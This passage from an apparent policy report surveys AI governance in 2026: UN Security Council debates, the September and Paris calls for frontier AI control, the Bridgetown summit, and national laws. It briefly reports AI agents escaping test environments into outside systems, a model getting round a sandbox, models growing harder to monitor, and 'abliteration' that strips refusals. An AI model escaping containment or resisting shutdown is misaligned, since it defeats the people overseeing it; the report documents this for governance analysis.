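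Russia's position had shifted since 2023. Its deputy ambassador no longer seemed to doubt that the subject was ready for discussion, and said that reducing AI's risks meant first of all ensuring human control. But Russia wanted each state to decide on those controls itself, and international talks to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. In practice, consensus would give every participant a veto, and intergovernmental talks would give no vote to the companies, three of whose leaders had just briefed the Council.

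| Member | On control | Who decides | Who checks | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Progress must not outrun control | States together | A global mechanism | UN |
| United Kingdom | The companies' warnings are right | Governments, through global standards | Governments, with transparent companies | G20 |
| United States | No reason to pause | No global authority | Not specified | Dialogue only |
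| China | Humans keep the final say over military AI | Each state, within a framework agreed by consensus | Regulators, with cross-border cooperation | UN, with WAICO |
| Russia | Human control comes first | Each state | Each state, by implication | Intergovernmental talks |

"Human control" can mean that an officer approves a missile strike, or that engineers can shut down a model that resists being stopped. A government could ensure that an officer approves every strike and still be unable to shut down such a model. Agreement is limited even on weapons, since Russia, the United States, Britain and France had all voted against the General Assembly's demand for human control of nuclear command ten months earlier.

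### The elected members

The ten elected members have no veto, but a resolution needs votes from at least four of them to pass. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, gave the clearest support for France's claim that the Council should deal with AI. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), he said any technology that affects war, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. He also warned against both too much regulation and too little.

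The debate of September 2025 gives a fuller picture, because all ten elected members of the time took part. Their main subjects were war and inequality:

- **Korea** quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, and added that it might grow up to devour people
- **Greece** wanted the Council to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons
- **Pakistan** warned that AI leaves less time for diplomacy in a crisis, and **Slovenia** that algorithms have no conscience
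- **Panama** and **Sierra Leone** asked for international rules, in Sierra Leone's case to limit the power of a few countries and companies
- **Algeria**, **Somalia** and **Guyana** spoke about the digital divide; Algeria refused to let Africa become a "lab rat"
- **Denmark** called for states to reduce risks and counter misuse

Only South Korea's speech, which compared AI to a tiger cub, comes close to describing a loss of control over AI. Several of these countries would probably support a Council rule on military AI, but their speeches are weak evidence that they would support one on frontier models.

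### The November debate and the missing resolution

António Guterres brought frontier AI back to the Council on 24 November 2026. He repeated his Geneva requests for common baselines and shared ways to verify risks, and asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". He wanted governments to hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, AI-generated falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and states. He called integrating AI into nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe".

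In reply, Fu repeated most of the themes China had raised in September. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he opposed stretching the concept of national security, putting up technological barriers, and using a technological lead to violate other states' sovereignty. The article does not mention AI escaping human control.

Neither the September meeting nor the November debate is known to have led to a resolution or a presidential statement, which all fifteen members must accept. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace on 31 December 2025, but in their own names rather than the Council's, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Members have found it easier to agree on terrorism. They were due to adopt a presidential statement on it on 11 September 2026,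 their first in five years, after reportedly tense talks over the wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the speeches have some value because states that keep repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" contribute to customary international law, which grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. Such law may be forming slowly for weapons, but this is harder to see for frontier models, because custom needs consistent practice and the United States uses the same meetings to reject new global rules.

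The center does not think the permanent members agree enough to create a new body or agenda item for AI. It recommends regular briefings and more use of the experts who already monitor sanctions and other Council measures. It expects the permanent members to resist limits on military AI they are developing. It suggests the Council start with less disputed uses, such as AI tools for peacekeeping and early warning of conflict.

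## The calls for control of frontier AI in autumn 2026

While the Security Council discussed frontier AI without adopting anything, smaller groups of governments wrote their own texts. Norway and Finland launched theirs on 21 September 2026, France launched another on 9 November, and governments at a summit in Barbados issued one on 23 November. The September text contains stronger demands than any of the four summit declarations, but it never uses the word "catastrophic".

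### What prompted the calls

During the summer, AI agents that were supposed to stay inside test environments broke into outside systems. Several heads of AI companies then publicly asked for limits on their own industry. On the day of the September call, the UN's Scientific Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

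Days before the General Assembly's session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, the Center on International Cooperation reported. In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. That was a bold choice of words, because it put him on the side of the company leaders who wanted to slow down, whose fears Trump mocked from the same podium that day. On 23 September, Guterres warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

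Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said 135 leaders talked about AI that week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN had earlier reported that 128 out of 194 statements mentioned AI, and Gill's figure may include speeches outside the main debate. Both figures measure attention to AI, not agreement about it, because a president who asked for cheaper computing power counts the same as one who feared losing control of AI.

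### What the September call asks for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) fits on a single page. It cites AI systems that got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. It says AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", and then makes three requests:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks
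- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation
- **UN member states** should build on what exists and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

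Suppose an American developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. If governments had carried out the whole plan, the company would have tested for this ability before release, and an outside evaluator would have confirmed the result. The new institution would have set the threshold, helped verify that the model had crossed it, and called governments together. The call does not say what they should do at that meeting. The institution as described could not stop a release, though the US government might be able to.

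Two of the call's strongest words are weaker in context. "Mandatory" appears in the request to companies, and the call doesn't ask any government to pass a law. A company would meet the literal request by making tests compulsory under its own protocol, which several companies say they already do. The call asks UN members only to "explore" the institution, which a government could do by discussing it at a seminar.

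Even so, the September call connects two ideas that the summits had kept apart or left vague. The Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds, but a model crossing one would not trigger an international meeting. The UN resolutions created international bodies, but these did not deal with thresholds or verification.

The call describes the dangers of frontier models only as "serious risks to safety and security", but Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that dozens of leaders had called for action against "catastrophic risks" that week. Leaving out the word "catastrophic" probably made the call easier to sign, because it could base its argument on break-ins that had already happened, and governments did not have to accept any forecast about mass death. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophe but made almost no demands, so ranking the two texts by their use of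 the word "catastrophic" would put the less ambitious one first.

### The September signatories and the overlap with Bletchley

At launch the call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, either because another country had joined or because Finland was counted once for each of its signatories. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues, which does not name the new signatories.

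The table compares the 28 countries on the UK Government's Bletchley list with the launch list and with the Paris Call signatures published on 10 November.

| | September call, at launch | Paris Call, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 20 | 9 |
| Named in the Bletchley Declaration | 10: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | 5: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom |
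| Covered at Bletchley only through the EU | 4: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia | 1: Finland |
| Not part of Bletchley | 6: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa | 3: Bahrain, Norway, Sierra Leone |

Ten of the 28 Bletchley countries signed the September call when it came out. The 18 that did not sign included the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India, Brazil and the Republic of Korea. No permanent member of the Security Council signed at launch. Of the ten countries that had discussed testing with the companies on the second day at Bletchley, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore signed.

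These countries seem to have been absent for different reasons. The United States opposed the idea itself, and Trump rejected any international scheme for AI the next day. China wants the UN to lead on AI and might have been expected to support the third request, but verification would let outsiders check its developers, and it had dismissed talk of a slowdown a week earlier. Britain and France seem to have been competing for the role of organiser. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc noted. France's absence drew a headline at home in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but Macron was pressing for stronger controls at the UN that week, and he had his own text seven weeks later.

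The signatories are more varied than the Nordic sponsorship suggests. Kazakhstan signed two months after helping to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. South Africa and Türkiye signed too, although they had stayed off the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing of its signatories. This call is far more demanding, so their absence from New Delhi cannot have meant that they wanted less regulation of AI. The call may have appealed to poorer countries because its short text addresses development as well as safety. It proposes oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits and promises every region trusted evaluation.

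### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about 50 participants, some in Paris and others by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but his government did not sign the resulting call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents itself as groundwork for safe adoption and cites the September call among its foundations. It is several times as long as the September call, and its signatories include companies.

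The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments at launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the September call. Ten companies also supported the Paris call: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups did too, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

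A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. By 20 November the UN counted 17 states and 10 developers, and three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The French and Dutch versions of the declaration include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

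The Paris Call explicitly names loss of control as a risk from models that grow more autonomous or do not follow their developers' intentions. It also names misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Governments, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format so that outsiders can compare models. For technical help, they look to the network of safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit and has since removed "safety" from its name.

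In one promise that the September call did not ask for, developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. A dangerous system could cause harm before any customer sees it, so a rule about release would come too late. However, the promise covers only operations within a developer's control, and a developer cannot shut down copies of a model once people have downloaded its weights. Developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but the text does not specify what they should do about it.

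The clause on outside testing is much softer. Companies will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. Elsewhere in the text, companies promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with credible third-party evaluation. That would be a serious obligation, but only in countries that have such standards.

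The signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The September call, made by the larger group of leaders, directly asked governments to share such reports. Its request may have been firmer because no company had to agree to it.

Policy makers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, and recognise that laws should settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. The question of responsibility, which came up again in Barbados, matters to small states because a model built elsewhere might harm their banks or hospitals.

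### Bridgetown and Guterres's framework

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military uses. They expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips used to run AI, and stronger institutions for managing AI's risks. More than 250 people attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, but the accounts of the summit do not list the governments that endorsed the call. The call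 is therefore much weaker evidence of any one state's position than the September and Paris texts.

The organisers argue that development and safety are hard to separate. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. A country without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has entered its tax records, let alone stop it. The Scientific Panel had also just published a brief on testing AI systems in local languages. Models work worse in many of these languages and can be less safe, and an evaluator in London is unlikely to find a failure that appears only in a Caribbean creole.

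Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than the call. According to allAfrica (2026), she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power with OpenAI, but Caribbean governments buying together would have more. The switch would protect Barbados from models it had bought, but not from an agent that attacked from outside.

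Guterres used the summit for his largest proposal. He asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and to develop it within a year. It would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

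He also wanted greater openness about serious incidents and near misses. Gill had described the framework beforehand as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. This makes it easier to accept but leaves independent oversight unexplained, since an overseer needs a right to see the model that only a law or a contract can give. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading.

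### Putting the four questions to the texts

The Bridgetown column relies on the published summaries of the Call to Action and leaves out Guterres's separate request for a framework.

| Question | September call | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophic harm | No: "serious risks" | Partly: weapons misuse and "large-scale damages" | No |
| Names loss of control | Yes, as systems that evade safeguards | Yes, by name | No |
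| Commits governments to common testing or thresholds | Partly: calls for common standards and mentions thresholds | Yes to a common evaluation framework, still to be written; no thresholds | No |
| Supports an international body | Partly: "explore creating" one | No: existing networks, perhaps a "cooperation mechanism" | No |

The Paris Call is the first text for which the answer to the third question is yes, because its signatories commit themselves to a common framework. The Seoul ministers had only planned to work on the subject. But the Seoul text had the support of 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU, while the Paris Call began with six. If governments could combine the institution in the September call with the framework in the Paris Call, they would have most of a testing regime on paper. Five governments had signed both calls by 10 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland,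 the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only Canada and the Netherlands had been named at Bletchley.

### No deadlines and no great powers

Critics immediately called the Paris Call too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported this complaint from CeSIA, the French nonprofit that campaigns for red lines, and noted that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Aguirre had made a similar point about the September appeals, welcoming the words but saying governments should license AI companies, hold them and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous research, and bar from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements.

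The September call and the Paris Call also set no deadlines, and the only date at Bridgetown was the year in Guterres's request. The autumn's clearest deadlines were in the timetable that the White House set for its accord with six companies. A deadline does not guarantee action, as the Seoul ministers' unmet hopes for thresholds showed, but it lets outsiders see when governments have missed it.

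The absence of the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, is the more serious weakness. The Paris Call partly addresses this by including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as direct signatories. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta, although both had accepted commitments in Seoul and had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier. This suggests that Google and Meta objected to something in the call's text or its sponsorship, rather than to voluntary commitments in general.

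The sponsors have responded mostly by pointing to growing support. In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, presented the September call as a way to get better control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) argued that AI was developing too fast for countries to manage without international cooperation. Both calls stayed open to new signatures, and the September call gained twelve states in two months. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Mottley's account gives this some support, since she reported that participants had urged backing for an international initiative to keep frontier models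 under human control.

It is fair to cite momentum against the charge that nobody cares, but momentum does not bring in the missing powers. Twelve more signatures from countries without frontier developers would barely advance the call. Macron offered a better answer in his video message to Bridgetown, arguing that market access should depend on accepting the Paris principles. American companies want European customers, so such a rule could apply to them without their government's consent. It would also supply the enforcement that CeSIA and Aguirre found missing.

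The Paris Call contains no such condition, and France could not easily impose one alone, because the EU sets most of the rules for selling AI in its single market. The European Commission signed the September call, but neither it nor Germany, the EU's largest economy, was on the Paris lists of 9 and 10 November. Until they take up Macron's idea, a company can ignore the Paris Call without losing anything in Europe.

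## What signatory governments did at home

The EU's AI Act, unlike the Paris Call, carries penalties of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. In December 2026, the EU and South Korea were the only major signatories with a general law in force that required developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and South Korea has postponed most enforcement. In the United States, California law imposes this duty, and New York law will do so in 2027. Britain, Canada, Japan and India rely on voluntary cooperation, while China's binding rules mostly concern other harms.

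### The European Union's duties

The EU settled the AI Act's rules on frontier models just after the Bletchley summit. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the European Parliament voted for duties on their developers in June 2023. In November, about two weeks after the summit, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for such models and favouring codes of conduct, although all three had just endorsed the Declaration. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December anyway. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

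The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model because of its capabilities or impact. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developer must do:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
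- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk, since it also covers serious harm to fundamental rights. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyber offence among the dangers that developers must address. The EU has therefore made it a legal duty to address the main risks raised at Bletchley and Seoul.

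Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025 or by other adequate means. Most of the relevant companies signed the code. Meta refused at the time, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the legal duties apply to both.

In July 2026, the EU delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In the Act, that term covers sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement of the frontier rules began on 2 August 2026, as planned, though the original Act gives models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

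### How Brussels enforces them

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's risk assessments with the people who wrote them. If that is not enough, the European Commission can demand information, ask for access to the model, require measures to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or have the company withdraw it from the market.

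The testing power is the most unusual of these. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials may evaluate a model if a company's answers are inadequate or if the officials want to investigate a systemic risk. They can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for refusing at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the safety duties. The company has a right to reply before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

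The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

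The investigation has raised doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press think this exempts testing. However, Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and companies must notify the Commission while they are still building a model of this class. One way to reconcile these provisions is to apply the duties to development only if the model eventually goes on the market. But a company could then avoid the duties by shelving a model that had escaped, even though the law is meant to prevent loss of control.

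Capacity is the other weakness. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised the Paris summit's neglect of extreme risks. Three nonprofits complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

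The European Commission's AI Office is studying embedded evaluation, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's models, staff and records over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. Questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, and when the company may redact their reports. No developer has to admit such evaluators yet.

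### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Lawmakers had worked on earlier versions before the Bletchley Park summit.

Article 32 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. A system has to meet three conditions at once, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains for the news site ZDNet Korea:

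- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights

Korea's computing threshold is ten times the European one. A European model that passes its threshold is presumed dangerous, whereas in Korea the threshold is only one of the conditions. The Korean law also does not single out biological weapons or loss of control. A developer assessing risks to life could hardly leave out an engineered virus, but the law gives it more freedom to choose which scenarios to study.

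The penalties are very small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000 (Park, 2026). A company that neglects the safety duty would normally be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The science ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry compares the effect to "a regulatory moratorium" in documents quoted in an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A foreign developer with enough revenue or users in Korea must still appoint a local representative, which matters because most frontier developers are foreign.

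The OECD notes that the law also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis.

Some members of parliament find the Act too weak. In August 2026, ten members led by Kim Sung-won, of the opposition People Power Party, introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage models posing a grave risk to national security or public safety. Another bill, from the governing Democratic Party, would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the dangers of connecting it to outside systems. Both were among nine amendments introduced in six weeks (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). On 6 November the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). That decision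 leaves room for the two bills, which have not yet become law.

### Washington: voluntary tests and unfinished bills

No American federal law requires a developer to assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The closest was a reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule required companies to share test results but did not require them to make the models safer, and it ended with the order in January 2025.

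Federal bodies test models, but companies can decline without penalty, both at the Commerce Department's centre and under the June 2026 order. The audits promised in the September accord are also voluntary.

The government has one much stronger tool, the export control law that Lutnick used against Anthropic that same June. Breaking an export order carries heavy penalties, but the law imposes no general duty to look for dangers, and nobody outside the government can predict when it will apply. Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean AI official, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

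Several US bills would place legal duties on AI developers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had taken part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would study loss of control, among other dangers. More recent proposals would also let federal officials block dangerous models.

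None of these proposals is law. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, sees this as a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

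### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more exactly than any summit text. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These thresholds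 are low enough that the law also covers disasters smaller than the worst ones feared at the summits.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

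These duties resemble the promises companies made in Seoul, except that a company can now be sued for breaking its own framework. Companies still choose their own thresholds, and California does not test models itself.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. Large developers must publish safety policies and transparency reports, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, as 김 notes. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, and the state had begun registering them by mid-November 2026.

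The federal government, which signed the summit texts, has been trying to block or remove such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The states have not simply given way, as New York's registrations show. The strongest American duties on catastrophic risk come from state governments, which did not sign any of the summit texts.

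### The British bill that has not arrived

Britain created the best-known public testing body but has never passed a law requiring AI companies to cooperate with it. In a March 2023 policy paper, before the Bletchley summit, the Conservative government preferred to let existing regulators apply broad principles. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new Labour government repeated the aim in softer words in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a new government's plans, but did not include a bill.

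In November 2024 Peter Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the safety institute more independence from ministers. By June 2025, according to press reports, he wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright, and ministers had delayed it until at least the next session of Parliament. A wider bill has more opponents, and the dispute over whether developers may train models on artists' work without permission had already held up other legislation.

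Parliament has still not passed the promised duty, so Britain has no compulsory safety checks for frontier models. Companies give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily and face no fine for refusing. The institute's tests have produced useful results, including the discovery that Kimi K3 could get round a sandbox, but it cannot order a developer to fix what it finds.

### Canada and Japan

Canada began work on AI legislation earlier than Britain and got further. In June 2022, more than a year before Bletchley, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The original text mostly addressed harm to individuals and biased decisions, but in late 2023 the industry minister proposed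 amendments to cover general-purpose systems too.

Canada's AI bill died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. Parliament has passed no replacement, and Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said he would put economic benefits ahead of regulation. Canada still has a voluntary code for advanced AI from September 2023 and a safety institute, founded in November 2024, that does research but cannot compel a developer to submit a model. Canada has been more ambitious abroad. It signed both of the autumn calls and has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the nonprofits asked EU leaders to support in their letter.

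Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that came fully into force that September, but its purpose is to promote research and use. Businesses must try to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, advise companies and publicise their findings, but the law contains no fines and no threshold for frontier models. The government expected Japanese companies to follow official guidance without fines. That may well be right, but it is less certain that foreign developers would do the same.

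Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The institute publishes voluntary guides to evaluating AI and testing it for weaknesses, but it is not a regulator. Japan also led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, released two days before the Bletchley summit. In it, the G7 asks developers to examine risks such as models that copy themselves or help people develop biological weapons.

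### China and India

China requires checks on AI models, but they do not focus on catastrophic risk. Rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023, before Bletchley, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test for dozens of risks, mostly related to political content, discrimination, commercial secrets and personal rights. The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices also put their own test questions to models before allowing a release. They can order a company to suspend a service, and other laws on data and cybersecurity provide for fines.

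The rules cover services offered to the public in China, regardless of the computing power used, and exclude models that a laboratory uses only internally. They would therefore not cover a model that refused to shut down during internal testing, and lawyers argue that the same might be true of the rules in Europe. Since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has also provided for the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a basis for stricter rules but does not itself require developers to test for loss of control, and the safety frameworks that describe that danger remain guidance.

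India has no AI statute. In March 2024, four months after Bletchley, its IT ministry told large platforms to get government permission before releasing AI models that were under-tested or unreliable. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. In its guidelines of November 2025, the government concluded that existing laws could deal with most risks and recommended voluntary measures for now. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, built as a network of universities and other research bodies. The institute cannot require developers to hand over a model, and developers face no specific penalty for failing to assess catastrophic risk.

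### Australia's plan

In November 2026 Australia, another Bletchley signatory, announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers that want to do business there to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, according to 김. The plans also include a dedicated regulator. A review published with the plan found that OpenAI had not disclosed enough about its agent's intrusion into a government system. The government has not yet decided which models the law would cover or when it would start.

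### Endorsements and duties side by side

In the table, "all four" means the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration. "September call" and "Paris Call" are the two texts of autumn 2026. The last column gives the date of the current rule or, if there is none, of the main attempt to make one.

| Government | Texts endorsed | Legal duty on catastrophic risk | Enforcer and highest penalty | Public testing | Dates |
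|---|---|---|---|---|---|
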